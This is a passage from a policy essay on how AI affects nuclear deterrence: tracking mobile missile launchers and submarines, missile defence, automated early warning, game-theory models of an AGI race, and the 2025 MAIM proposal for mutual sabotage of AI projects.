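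An attacker would also have to put sensors in waters that the other navy patrols. Stefanick (2025), in *Undersea nuclear forces*, points out that the defender can use the same technology to protect its submarines. Winter-Levy cites Stefanick's judgment that missile submarines will remain reliable for at least 20 years. That is a long forecast for anything involving AI, but better software does little about many of the obstacles, such as the size of the ocean, the physics of sound and the short battery life of drones.

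### Launchers on land

Russia and China carry many of their missiles on large trucks, which hide in tunnels or under netting and move at night or under cloud. The United States probably collects more satellite pictures and intercepted signals than its analysts can look at, and AI is good at this kind of sorting. China parades its launchers through Beijing, which provides plenty of pictures for training foreign software to recognize them.

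Bracken (2026), in *An AI-Driven Second Nuclear Age*, thinks AI can now combine phone hacks, drones and satellites to learn the habits of military targets that used to be safe because they moved. He compares this to car insurance. American insurers offer a discount to drivers who install an app that records how fast they drive, where they go and whether they stop at stop signs, which teaches the company enough about their habits to tell a parent from a teenager. His earlier report, FPRI's *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (2020), had warned that the hunt was spilling over into nuclear forces.

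The analogy leaves out that drivers agree to be tracked in exchange for a discount, while a missile crew can leave its phones in the barracks and change its route. Bracken himself writes that no advantage of this kind lasts long. But crews fall into habits, and American plans for attacking Soviet mobile missiles relied partly on knowing how the Soviet Union usually moved them.

A truck that has been found can also still escape, because it keeps moving while the weapon is in flight. At 30 kilometres an hour, a truck that can leave the road could be anywhere within about 79 square kilometres after ten minutes, but within only about three after two minutes. Doubling its speed quadruples the area. In Geist and Lohn's model, destroying one launcher with confidence using submarine missiles ten minutes away would take three of the larger American warheads or five of the smaller ones. One or two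 nuclear cruise missiles fired from close by would be enough. Destroying 100 launchers from a distance would therefore take 300 to 500 warheads, not counting those needed for silos and submarine bases.

In 1996 the head of the US Air Force predicted that by around 2025 the United States would be able to "find, fix or track, and target anything that moves" on the Earth's surface. Lin (2025), in *More Data Is Not the Answer*, quotes this as a warning against optimism. The war in Iran was a reasonable test of the prediction, and about a third of Iran's arsenal seemed untouched after a month of bombing. An attack on a nuclear power would have to leave far less of the arsenal intact within minutes or hours, although the attacker could use nuclear weapons and would probably have prepared for years.

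### How good is good enough

If a country hides 100 launchers and an attacker has the same independent chance of destroying each one, the chance of destroying all of them is the chance for one launcher raised to the 100th power.

| Chance of destroying each launcher | Average number that survive | Chance of destroying all 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 | 0.003% |
| 99% | 1 | 37% |
| 99.9% | 0.1 | 90% |

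Raising an attacker's success rate against each launcher from 90% to 99% turns a hopeless attack into one that might work. Small changes also help the side hiding the launchers. If some netting and a few decoys lower that rate from 99.9% to 99%, the chance of destroying every launcher falls from 90% to 37%. Even a 90% chance of destroying them all leaves a one-in-ten chance that at least one survives to fire.

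Advocates of damage limitation would object that losing two cities is very different from losing 20. By that standard, even the result in the first row of the table is worth something to an attacker, so the hider has reason to worry well before the attacker gets to 99%.

The assumption of independence is probably wrong, which could favour either side. If a new kind of decoy fools the attacker's software once, it may fool it 100 times. Suppose the attacker has a 99.9% chance of destroying each of 100 launchers, but also a 5% chance that such a flaw ruins the whole attack. Its chance of complete success falls only from 90% to about 86%, but if the flaw is there, it faces 100 surviving launchers instead of one or two.

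The hider's launchers can also share a weakness, such as a single link that carries orders to all of them. Suppose an attacker has a 90% chance of destroying each launcher. Its chance of escaping retaliation is 0.003%, but this rises to about 50% if it also has an even chance of cutting that link. To do as well by tracking alone, it would need a 99.3% chance of destroying each launcher. Breaking the command system could therefore be worth more to an attacker than a great deal of progress in finding launchers.

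### Command systems

Governments do not rely on a single link to command their nuclear forces. The American command system consists of more than 150 separate systems, including satellites, radars and airborne command posts, and some countries have bunkers about 700 metres underground. AI would add little to an attack on a bunker whose location is already known.

Hacking is more plausible, and AI has recently become much better at it. An attacker might blind the defender's early-warning system or delay the defender's orders long enough to destroy more launchers. But the attacker would need to stay inside the network for a long time, and if the defender found the intruder, it might think a war was starting. The attacker also could not test its software on the real system, and the defender can use AI to find the flaws in its own systems first.

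Even a successful attack might not prevent retaliation. British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister that may tell the commander what to do if the country has been destroyed, and the Soviet Union built Perimetr so that it could retaliate even if its leaders had been killed. Outsiders know very little about the flaws in nuclear networks, so any confident public claim that they are secure or vulnerable is mostly guesswork.

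### Missile defence

AI could help with the hardest problem in missile defence, telling warheads from decoys. Suppose a first strike leaves the enemy with ten launchers carrying one warhead each, and the attacker has 30 interceptors, each with a 70% chance of hitting its target. If the attacker can identify the warheads, it can fire three interceptors at each and has about a 75% chance of stopping all ten. If every warhead travels with nine decoys that look just like it, the attacker has to choose among 100 objects, and about eight of the ten warheads land.

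A first strike that destroyed only 90% of the launchers would leave enough to retaliate, but a missile defence that could tell warheads from decoys might make it a gamble that a state would seriously consider. But the defence's software would have to learn what Russian or Chinese decoys look like, and those countries control what their tests show and could stage misleading ones. They could also avoid the defence with weapons such as Russia's nuclear torpedo.

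The United States is already trying to build a much larger defence, Golden Dome. Winter-Levy cites an estimate of about $3.5 trillion over 20 years for a system that might stop North Korea's missiles but not Russia's. Decoys may be less reliable than critics of missile defence have assumed. CSIS's *Countermeasures, Penetration Aids, and Missile Defense* notes that recent combat has upset many old assumptions about them, though that combat did not involve Russian or Chinese long-range missiles.

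### Does AI help the hider more?

In 2017 RAND brought nuclear specialists and AI researchers together to discuss how AI might affect deterrence by 2040. One group, mostly nuclear specialists, thought AI could learn to track an enemy's launchers. Another group, which included an expert on software that generates fake images, thought the side hiding the launchers would always be able to fool such a system.

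Edward Geist developed the second view in his 2023 book *Deterrence Under Uncertainty*, which Lin reviewed. Geist argues that more data will not give an attacker a perfect picture, for two reasons:

- Some of the data will be false, and the attacker needs a theory about which reports to ignore. It cannot get that theory from the same data.
- As reports pile up, the work of finding a picture that fits them all can grow faster than any computer can manage.

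The second argument seems weaker. Lin points out that it applies to the worst case, and that most real cases may be easier. Computers can also find approximate answers much faster than perfect ones, and Winter-Levy does not call the problem unsolvable. But an approximate answer is not much use to an attacker who needs all 100 launchers, and a clever enemy will try to create the worst case.

The argument about false data is stronger, because AI is good at producing it. Geist imagines "fog-of-war machines", which another review, Karadeniz's *Deterrence under Uncertainty* (2025), describes as combining deepfakes, fake signals and radar deception. Hiders also know their own forces. They can build a copy of a tracking system and test decoys against it for years, while the attacker gets one attempt and cannot rehearse it.

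The best answer to Geist is that the two sides may not be equally good at AI. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, argues that a large lead could make a disarming strike possible. A hider who is far behind may not know which decoys still work. Winter-Levy and Lalwani reply that many countermeasures are cheap and simple, such as putting netting over roads or driving trucks faster. They concede that if AI improves faster than rivals can adapt, there could be dangerous periods when one side is exposed. An attacker might also get better at reading intelligence it already collects, and its rival would see no sign of the change. The next section discusses whether a superintelligence might invent entirely new weapons.

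Deception can also undermine deterrence, which works only if the attacker knows that some launchers will survive. If decoys persuade the attacker that it has found all 100 launchers when it has found 60 real ones and 40 fakes, they make an attack more likely. The defender would do better to let the attacker know that decoys exist, but not which launchers are fake.

### The damage fear can do

A tracking system can cause harm even if it doesn't work. Geist and Lohn thought a system that almost works might be more dangerous than one that does, because nobody can be sure what it can do.

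Russia had planned to rely mainly on mobile missiles and scrap the large silo missiles it inherited from the Soviet Union. Geist and Lohn think Russia changed course because it worried that the United States could track its mobile missiles. It began developing the Sarmat, a heavy silo missile with many warheads. The Sarmat would probably not survive a first strike, so Russia would be under pressure to launch it before the attack arrived.

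Building more launchers also makes a country's arsenal harder to destroy. If an attacker has a 99% chance of destroying each launcher, increasing the number from 100 to 300 cuts the attacker's chance of destroying them all from 37% to 5%. But the other side sees only a rival tripling its arsenal. A frightened government can also send its trucks out more often and drive them faster, which makes accidents more likely, or let junior officers decide when to fire in case headquarters is cut off. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, likewise expect threatened governments to take large risks to keep their ability to retaliate.

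Horowitz infers from this that the more confident a country is that it could retaliate, the less likely it is to use AI in dangerous ways in its own nuclear forces. He admits there is little evidence yet. But the claim is plausible, and it suggests that American tracking software might lead Russia or China to hand more of its nuclear decisions to machines.

### AI inside nuclear command

A government that fears a surprise attack wants earlier warning, and AI could scan satellite data for missile launches faster than people can. The AI would have to learn mostly from simulations, because there have been almost no real nuclear attacks. An enemy might also fool it by faking an attack or disguising a real one.

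False alarms would be hard to avoid. A year has about 526,000 minutes, so software that checked for an attack once a minute and was wrong only once in a million checks would raise a false alarm about every two years. In 1983 a Soviet warning system reported incoming American missiles, and Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, correctly decided that it was a malfunction. An officer who had spent years with software that was nearly always correct about everything else might have believed the warning.

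Automation bias is people's tendency to trust machines too much. Horowitz thinks this bias will be worst when a technology is new and users expect too much of it, and that they may later trust it too little.

There are also good reasons to expect caution. Armies want their weapons to work, and leaders rarely want to give up control over them. Better software could even make early warning safer, since a leader who learns of a launch a few minutes sooner has more time to think. The major powers have also promised to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons, as a later section describes.

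But a leader might want to automate a nuclear threat because a machine cannot back down. Schwartz and Horowitz asked British members of Parliament and members of the public to imagine that Russia had invaded Estonia and threatened nuclear war if NATO intervened. Some tests, but not all, suggested that people found the threat more believable or were more willing to give in when an automated system would carry it out. Members of the public also thought automation made an accident more likely. The results suggest why a government might be tempted to automate, though an imagined crisis is a poor guide to a real one.

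Arms Control Today's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026) calls the promise to keep a human in the loop necessary but insufficient, because governments have not agreed on what it means. This seems right, since an officer with four minutes to decide and a screen that reports an attack with 99% confidence is technically in the loop but has little chance to question the warning. The editorial also proposes automatic "firebreaks" in command systems and calls on nuclear powers to give up plans for immediate retaliation. Giving up those plans would probably help more than firebreaks, but a government that fears losing its launchers would find it the hardest step to take.

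### Why this is harder to ban than interceptors

The ABM Treaty relied partly on radars that satellites could photograph. A country could improve its tracking of launchers by installing new software to read pictures it already has, which would leave satellites nothing new to photograph.

A model that picks out trucks in satellite pictures can also monitor traffic or help after an earthquake, and sonar software that finds missile submarines also protects merchant ships from other submarines. The ABM Treaty could ban certain missile tests because they were visible, but nobody outside the building can see a government test its software on old pictures of launchers.

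Inspection would be awkward too. Mobile launchers are safe only if they can stay hidden, so a government that opened them to inspection might help an attacker find them.

Missile defence would be easier to limit than the other escape routes, because even the best software needs interceptors and radars. Hacking would be the hardest to limit. Two governments could promise to stay out of each other's nuclear command networks, but neither could check whether the other had kept its promise, and each would have reason to keep looking for a way in.

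Participants in RAND's workshops thought that the AI used for tracking might be hard to control, but that governments could monitor the drones and other platforms that carry the sensors. Geist and Lohn also suggested banning weapons that could destroy mobile launchers from coming within a certain distance of them, since an attacker farther away would need a great many warheads to succeed.

This is probably the most practical idea, because inspectors could check where aircraft and missiles are based. But the United States would give up a lot, since the forces it keeps near China are also there to defend Japan and Taiwan. Ships and stealth aircraft could also cross the line in a crisis, when the limit would matter most.

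## The belief that the first to build advanced AI wins outright, 2014 to 2026

Each military use of AI described so far would give a country some advantage that a rival could hope to counter. A more sweeping belief is that the first country to build a superintelligence, meaning AI far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, would gain a permanent lead. A government that believes this has a strong reason to refuse limits on AI, because it could lose for good if it held back while a rival went ahead.

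### From a philosopher's phrase to a proposal to Congress

The philosopher Nick Bostrom popularised the term "decisive strategic advantage", meaning a lead large enough to let its holder dominate all rivals for good, in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He thought that whether anyone gained one would depend heavily on how fast AI improved. If AI went from roughly human ability to far beyond it within days or weeks, the leading project would probably have no close rivals. If the change took decades, several projects would probably reach that level at about the same time.

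By 2024 the idea had reached American policy. Katzke and Futerman (2024) quote its main advocates in their critique, *The Manhattan Trap*. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote that superintelligence would give "a decisive military advantage, perhaps comparable only with nuclear weapons". Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wanted a coalition of democracies to use AI to achieve "robust military superiority", and described the possible result as an "eternal 1991", after the year the Soviet Union collapsed. In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that can match people at most important tasks.

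Advocates differ on what the winner would gain. Karl Mueller of RAND lists four of their hopes in his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of papers that RAND and Perry World House commissioned. The winner might get weapons and hacking tools that no other country could resist, defences that would stop a large nuclear strike, explosive economic growth, or the ability to manipulate a rival's politics. Such defences would end mutual vulnerability directly. Economic growth would leave it intact, so the winner would be richer but would still have to be careful because its population would be vulnerable.

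### How a short lead could become a lasting one

Technological leads usually shrink as rivals copy what works. Those who expect AI to be different argue that the first country whose AI can do most AI research would then improve its AI faster than everyone else.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that one country is six months ahead and both progress at the same speed. It stays six months ahead, which may not be much of an advantage. Now suppose that once AI reaches a certain level, it takes over the research and makes progress ten times as fast. The leader reaches that level first, and in the six months before its rival gets there, it makes as much progress as it would have made in five years at the old speed.

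The rival then speeds up too, and the gap stops growing. In calendar time the leader is still only six months ahead, although its AI is much better. A faster pace does not by itself make a lead permanent. For that, either each improvement must speed up the next, so that the leader keeps pulling away, or the leader must use its six months to do something its rival cannot undo, such as disabling the rival's AI projects or its nuclear forces.

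Katzke and Futerman similarly think a decisive lead requires an extremely rapid jump in military ability and a way to defeat nuclear deterrence. They think gradual progress would give other countries time to build their own superintelligence or attack the leader's project.

Theft could also shorten the lead. If the rival steals a copy of the leader's model after three months, it gets the same faster researcher, and most of the gap disappears at once. Katzke and Futerman note that the Manhattan Project leaked key information to the Soviet Union despite its secrecy.

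### What Washington and Beijing say

In July 2025 President Trump told an AI summit that America had started the AI race and "is going to win it", according to the White House. The same month his administration published *America's AI Action Plan*, which called for the United States to have "the most powerful AI systems in the world". The plan put equal emphasis on America leading in the use of AI.

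Trump later said that "whoever wins the AI race is going to win AI", according to Grabien's transcript, *Trump*. Taken literally, this is almost a tautology. He also called AI "bigger than the internet". At a White House event in 2026 he said that the United States was far ahead of China, and National Herald's *Donald Trump touts AI lead, hits China and Europe on energy* describes him as presenting AI as the key to future military and economic supremacy.

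None of these statements goes as far as Bostrom's idea. "Dominance", a word the White House also uses, can mean that American companies sell the best products. The administration uses "super intelligence" as a name for AI in general, which makes it easy to read too much into its promises. When the White House's *Lead the World in SI* promises to keep "technological leadership" in American hands, it groups super intelligence with digital assets and advanced manufacturing, which suggests ordinary industrial policy.

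Chinese statements are no clearer. In July 2026 Xi Jinping gave a speech on AI that, according to CSIS's *Red Kraken*, cast Beijing as the leader of a new global AI order. CSIS, an American think tank, took this as a declared intention to dominate the United States in the AI race, but leading an order could also mean writing its rules. A paper from Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre at a leading Beijing university, concedes that "No major power wants to fall behind", but argues that dangers from AI spread across borders and that the two governments should discuss safety at their next high-level meeting.

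There may also be more than one race. Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI "race"?* (2026) discusses how differently the two countries are pursuing AI. RAND (2026) describes five separate contests, including races to build AGI, to turn AI into military power and to adopt it across the economy. A country could build AGI first but fall behind in adopting AI across its economy. But a government that believed AGI would bring a decisive strategic advantage would care mostly about building it first, since it would expect that to settle the other contests.

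### Why the belief blocks a limit

A simple game illustrates the problem. Two rival states each choose whether to accept a limit on AI or to race. The payoffs below are hypothetical and are for one of the states.

| | Rival accepts the limit | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| State accepts the limit | 3 | 0 if leads are reversible, -10 if a lead is decisive |
| State races | 2 if leads are reversible, 5 if a lead is decisive | 1 |

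If leads are reversible, a state that expects its rival to hold back should hold back too, since holding back then gives it a payoff of 3 and racing gives it 2. Racing alone brings a temporary advantage, but the rival then catches up, and both have spent resources on the race. This resembles the position of two countries with secure second strikes, where cheating on a limit could do little harm.

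If a lead is decisive, racing alone is worth 5 and the state should cheat. Governments don't know whether a lead would be decisive, so suppose a state gives that a probability of *q*. Racing alone is then worth 2(1 - *q*) + 5*q*, or 2 + 3*q*. When *q* is greater than one-third, this is more than the 3 the state gets if both sides keep the agreement, so it is better off racing even if it is certain that its rival will comply.

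The exact threshold depends on the payoffs. If winning outright were worth 8 instead of 5, it would fall to one-sixth.

Below the threshold, a limit can work only if each side is confident enough that the other will comply, because a state that holds back alone risks losing 10. The table shows how much confidence each side needs.

| Chance that a lead is decisive | Value of racing alone | Confidence in the rival's restraint needed to accept a limit |
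|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.0 | 50% |
| 10% | 2.3 | 74% |
| 20% | 2.6 | 88% |
| 30% | 2.9 | 98% |

The belief makes arms control harder even when governments aren't convinced of it. A government that thinks there is a one-in-five chance of a decisive lead needs to be almost 90% sure that its rival isn't cheating. Satellites could give the parties to the ABM Treaty that sort of confidence.

The game may also overstate the payoff when both sides race. Each side gets 1, whether or not a lead can be decisive. If a lead is decisive and each side has an even chance of getting it, the average payoff is halfway between 5 and -10, or -2.5. Both sides would then gain much more from a limit, but they would be just as tempted to break it.

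### The commitment problem

Political scientists call this a commitment problem. Both sides would gain from a deal, but neither can bind itself to keep the deal once it would benefit from breaking it. Rivals often manage such problems because they expect to keep dealing with each other, so a country that cheats can expect retaliation. Under the ABM Treaty, for example, either side could have retaliated if the other cheated. But if cheating gave one country a decisive lead in AI, its rival would be unable to respond.

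Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, analyzed a more detailed game for RAND. Each of two countries either develops AGI at a normal pace or accelerates by putting less effort into reducing risks. Exactly one gets there first. If either accelerates, both suffer a loss, which represents dangers such as an AI that nobody can control.

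Suppose that coming first is worth 10 and coming second is worth 2, and that accelerating alone raises a country's chance of coming first from 50% to 75%. The extra 25% is worth a quarter of the difference between first and second place, or 2. If the shared cost is below 2, both countries accelerate, although both would be better off if neither did. If the cost is above 2, restraint by both is stable. When the gap between first and second place grows from 8 to 20, the cost has to be above 5 to have the same effect. (In this model the country that comes second still gets something, because it benefits from AGI once the other has built it. Someone who believes in a decisive lead would say that it could lose everything.)

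The countries can end up racing even when the harm is great. If one has already accelerated, both will suffer the harm anyway, so the other gains nothing by holding back. They can reach an agreement only if each expects the other to agree.

Abraham and colleagues then let the countries choose repeatedly, with some chance in each round that AGI arrives and ends the game. Each country can threaten to race from then on if the other cheats. This threat can sustain an agreement if, until AGI arrives, both countries benefit more from steady development than from a race, and if enough rounds are left for the threat to matter. On average, 19 more years pass without AGI if its chance of arriving is 5% a year, but only one if the chance is 50%. A government that thinks AGI is close therefore has less to fear from being punished for cheating, even if it doubts that the lead would be decisive.

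RAND's model assumes that both countries see the same risks and rewards, which RAND acknowledges may not be true of real governments. This matters because one government's belief in a decisive lead is enough to cause a race. If American leaders put the chance of such a lead at 50% and Chinese leaders put it at 5%, the Americans will race, and the Chinese will race too because they know the Americans will.

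In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, another set of RAND models, Root (2026) finds that sudden "wonder weapons" and the option of striking first make the contest less stable. Like Abraham and colleagues, Root finds that a shared risk of catastrophe could make cooperation possible. In *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, Martin and Kelly (2026) go further and argue that mutual restraint is the rational choice for each state. In the simple game above, this holds only if each government thinks a decisive lead fairly unlikely and has good reason to trust the other to comply.

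### The case that a race defeats itself

The argument for racing assumes that superintelligence would give a decisive lead, and that governments know this and care above all about survival. Katzke and Futerman accept both assumptions but argue that they make a race extremely dangerous, for three reasons.

1. **War.** If China or Russia expected an American superintelligence to cancel its nuclear deterrent, it would have reason to attack American data centres and chip factories first. It might hope to keep the fighting limited by using hackers or conventional missiles. Katzke and Futerman cite a war game about a race to advanced AI in which the countries that were behind regularly went to war.
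2. **Loss of control.** A decisive lead requires very fast progress, which leaves little time to learn how to control the result. An AI that could defeat the armed forces of a superpower would also be a mortal danger to the country that built it.
3. **Concentration of power.** The few people in charge of such an AI would have a decisive advantage over their own country too, which would make a coup much easier. A race to save democracy from China could end democracy at home.

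They see only three ways for the United States to race without a serious risk of war. Its rivals might not understand what superintelligence would mean, but then there would be nobody to race against. The United States might keep the project secret, but they think that unlikely because of the data centres and electricity it would need. Or its rivals might believe they could win, but then the race would be so close that nobody would have time for safety.

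Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers to hold back if the other does and to race if the other races. The first game works the same way when *q* is below one-third. Katzke and Futerman give each state 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. A lone racer gets 2 and a lone abstainer gets 0. With those payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than about an 11% chance that its rival will too, so they think inspections could be far from perfect and still work.

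That figure depends on giving the lone abstainer a payoff of 0, which fits poorly with Katzke and Futerman's own assumptions. They say that being at a rival's mercy is the worst thing that can happen to a state, and a rival's decisive lead would put the abstainer in that position. If the abstainer's payoff is -10, a state needs to be about 58% sure its rival will abstain before it does the same. That threshold is no longer very low, though it is still much lower than the 88% or 98% in the earlier table, because Katzke and Futerman think even the winner of a race would gain little.

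The people making the decision may also give these dangers less weight. The third threatens citizens more than it threatens a president who expects to be in charge of the AI. An official who thinks American engineers can control a superintelligence will discount the second. Katzke and Futerman themselves give an example in which American leaders think there is a 10% chance of losing control if they build a superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build one if they don't. If those leaders consider Chinese domination no better than extinction, they will build it.

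Katzke and Futerman's solution is an agreement that lowers the 20% chance of a Chinese superintelligence. If inspections convinced American leaders that the chance was 5%, they would do better to hold back. Katzke and Futerman are optimistic that inspections could do this because building a superintelligence would currently require enormous data centres, which are easy to see. They concede that inspection would become harder if developers could train a superintelligence in many small places or with much less computing power.

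### Would the winner escape retaliation?

The political scientist James Fearon, who wrote another chapter in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, rejects the first assumption. He thinks a country with AGI could not safely invade a country with a well-protected nuclear arsenal unless AGI made a disarming strike reliable or provided a nearly perfect defence.

Some of his reasons are the familiar ones about decoys and attacks that nobody can rehearse. He adds that a threatened country could change how it delivers its weapons. It could keep missile submarines in a lake inside its own borders, such as Lake Superior or Lake Baikal, where foreign navies can't hunt them. It could also smuggle small bombs into its rival's cities, as criminals smuggle drugs. And even a superintelligence can't predict some things, such as which plan a general will choose by tossing a coin in private.

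Wealth would not help much either. North Korea has a tiny economy, 7% of the population of the United States and 2% of China's, yet its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. Fearon compares war before nuclear weapons to wrestling, in which the stronger side usually wins. A crisis between nuclear powers is more like an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a greater risk of nuclear war, so a side that cares more can outbid a richer one. Even if AGI made the American economy many times larger, the United States still could not conquer China. Fearon therefore sees much less reason to race, or to attack a rival's AI projects.

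Some of his answers are worrying in their own right. If governments hid bombs in each other's cities, they would still be mutually vulnerable, but the situation would be much less stable than one with missiles in submarines, because inspectors could not count the bombs and a thief might find one.

He also sets aside the most extreme possibilities. He admits that his argument would fail if AGI could control the minds of enemy leaders. But he thinks that if we assume AGI could do anything physics permits, we can say nothing useful about policy. He adds that there would be no reason to race either, because nobody could trust even their own government with such power. This is a fair complaint about how people argue, but it does not show that the extreme possibilities are impossible, and people who believe in a decisive lead mostly have unfamiliar abilities in mind.

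Fearon's argument is about conquering nuclear powers. He accepts that the first country to use AGI in battle might seize territory that matters less to its rival, and he mentions a possible Chinese attempt to disable American forces at the start of an attack on Taiwan. That would be decisive for Taiwan but a severe, limited loss for Washington, closer to a payoff of 0 than one of -10 in the game.

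### The American monopoly of 1945 to 1949

The United States was once the only country with a revolutionary weapon, the atomic bomb. Its monopoly lasted from 1945 until August 1949, when the Soviet Union tested a bomb it had built with help from its spies. During those four years the Soviet Union tightened its control over Eastern Europe, and in 1948 it blockaded West Berlin. The American monopoly did not force Moscow out of Eastern Europe.

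The early American nuclear monopoly is limited evidence against the idea that being first is enough. The United States had few bombs at first, its bombers would have had to carry them a long way to Soviet targets, and it chose not to fight a preventive war. A country with a superintelligence might produce new weapons much faster, or have leaders more willing to use them. Stalin had no guarantee of American restraint and hurried to build a bomb, and the leaders of a country losing an AI race would presumably do the same.

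### How big the lead is, and how fast it could matter

The American lead in AI is much shorter than the country's nuclear lead was. In late 2026 the best downloadable Chinese models are some months behind the best American ones. The real gap may be different, because companies also keep some models to themselves, as Anthropic did with Mythos in April.

Mueller suggests that China's leaders might choose to be a "fast follower", letting Americans build advanced AI first, stealing what they can and then putting the technology to better use. They might also doubt that the US government could take effective control of an AGI that a private company had built. Abraham and colleagues point out that the advantage could even go to whoever comes second, which would remove the reason to race.

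Turning an invention into military power also takes time. Fearon writes that if an AGI designed a brilliant drone swarm, people would still have to build factories, settle thousands of small decisions and teach an army to use it. Mueller expects AGI to take more than a few years to spread through major economies and armed forces. In the earlier example, the leader had six months before its rival's research sped up too. If the leader needed three years to build and deploy a new weapon, the rival would have had its own AGI for most of that time.

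Automated research could change this by shortening the time needed to design weapons, and robots might shorten the time needed to build them. More importantly, an AI that became good enough at hacking could use its new abilities the same day, because they don't have to be built in a factory. Fearon concedes that a country which could find every intruder in its own networks while disabling its enemy's command systems would gain a large advantage in conventional war, at least for a while, but he does not know whether this is realistic. This is probably the most plausible route to a decisive lead, though nuclear forces that still work without their networks would limit even that lead.

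The chance of a decisive lead is probably small but not negligible, and it would grow if AI research sped up sharply while a rival was only a few months behind. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, writes in the same collection that decisions by AI companies already shift the competition within weeks or months, and he expects AI to speed it up.

### When leaders believe it anyway

Mueller thinks leaders' expectations matter more than how close AGI really is. A government that wrongly believed its rival was about to win might attack. Mueller adds that belief in a decisive lead is not enough to start a war, because the government must also expect to gain more than it loses by attacking.

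RAND's "Day After AGI" exercises, in which participants discussed how the American government should respond to a fictional AGI crisis, provide some evidence of how the belief affects advice. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports that in one scenario, Two Moonshots, participants who thought AGI would give a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have meant bypassing the government's normal procedures. The exercise can't show that the belief caused the preference, since people who already favour aggressive policies may also be more inclined to believe in decisive leads. But bypassing normal procedures would probably remove an opportunity for officials to question whether the belief is true.

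The RAND and Perry World House collection contains opposing views on whether a faster race would be safer. Sarah Kreps thinks the most dangerous period is before AGI, when governments have to guess how far their rivals have got, so a quick, open race might be safer than a long, secretive one. Brundage thinks racing makes companies and governments cut corners on safety and security. Kreps's argument depends on the race being open, but a government that expects the winner to take everything has a strong reason to hide its progress. If that belief is widespread, Brundage's worry seems more serious.

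The belief is persuasive partly because people imagine AI development as a race with a single finish line. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay from RAND's project on the geopolitics of AGI, instead treats it as many steps that add up over time. If that is right, a country that falls behind at one step can recover at the next, and has less reason to panic when its rival advances. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, want the United States to prepare to withstand whatever its rivals build, without trying to win the race or slow it down. Others who take the danger of a decisive lead more seriously would threaten to sabotage any project that came close to achieving one.

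## Mutual sabotage in place of retaliation: the MAIM proposal of 2025

In March 2025 Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, published *Superintelligence Strategy* with Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. They proposed that rival states deter any bid for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage the project. They called this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a name that echoes mutual assured destruction (MAD). The proposal is probably the most direct attempt so far to find in AI a mutual vulnerability like that between nuclear rivals.

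Critics responded within weeks. That September Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, answered most of them by name.

### From survival to sabotage

The argument starts with the concern that a government that alone had a superintelligence might gain a decisive strategic advantage over its rivals and threaten their survival. Hendrycks and Khoja think promises would not help, since an American promise to use a superintelligence only for peaceful purposes would not reassure Russia.

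The main concern in *Superintelligence Strategy* is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research without people and each generation builds the next. A country that kept control of this process might gain a lead its rivals could not close, while losing control would endanger everyone, including that country's allies. Rivals therefore have reason to stop the project whether they expect it to succeed or fail.

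Hendrycks and Khoja also think a rival could stop it. The most advanced AI needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in buildings so large and hot that owners can't easily put them underground. Security at most AI companies is lax, and a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. Fixing these weaknesses would take time and money that a company would rather spend on better AI.

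So a government that starts a recursion should expect its rivals to sabotage it. Knowing this, it should hold back, or agree with its rivals to go slowly and let them check that it does.

MAIM can be read as a prediction about what states will do or as advice about what they should do. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, criticised *Superintelligence Strategy* for blurring the two. Delaney's later review of the debate, *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* (ASI is artificial superintelligence), separated them. The prediction is that states will threaten and sabotage each other's projects whatever anyone recommends. The advice is to make this safer by talking about what would trigger sabotage, building data centres far from cities, accepting inspections and not hardening AI projects against attack. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, a 2025 survey of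 possible futures for AI, likewise suggests that a regime of threatened sabotage may arise by default.

### The ladder

The threats escalate in stages, starting with espionage to learn how far a rival has got. The next stages are covert sabotage, open cyberattacks, physical attacks on data centres, and finally wider hostilities against targets unrelated to AI.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence. In MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis writes that the rungs give the other side time to back down and let the saboteur find out whether mild measures are enough. They also make a government's threats of larger steps easier to believe, because it has already taken smaller ones.

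The step from cyberattacks to missiles is much bigger than the other steps. Delaney notes that governments already treat cyberattacks as fairly normal, while a missile strike on a rival's civilian AI project would be far outside accepted behaviour. Putting data centres in remote places would save lives in such a strike, but the strike would still be an attack on a nuclear power's territory.

Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to the American action then under way against Iran's nuclear programme. The war with Iran began five months later, so the example is poor evidence that such attacks stay limited, even against a country that, unlike China or Russia, could not retaliate with nuclear weapons.

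### What each threat puts at risk

| | MAD | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| What is exposed | Cities and the people in them | AI projects |
| What brings on the blow | A nuclear attack | A project that a rival judges to be a bid for dominance |
| When the blow falls | After the attack | Before the project is complete |
| What each side must be able to see | That missiles are coming, and that the other side's weapons would survive a first strike | How far the other side's research has got, and that the other side could disrupt its own |
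| What a struck state has lost | Its society | A project, and months or years of work |

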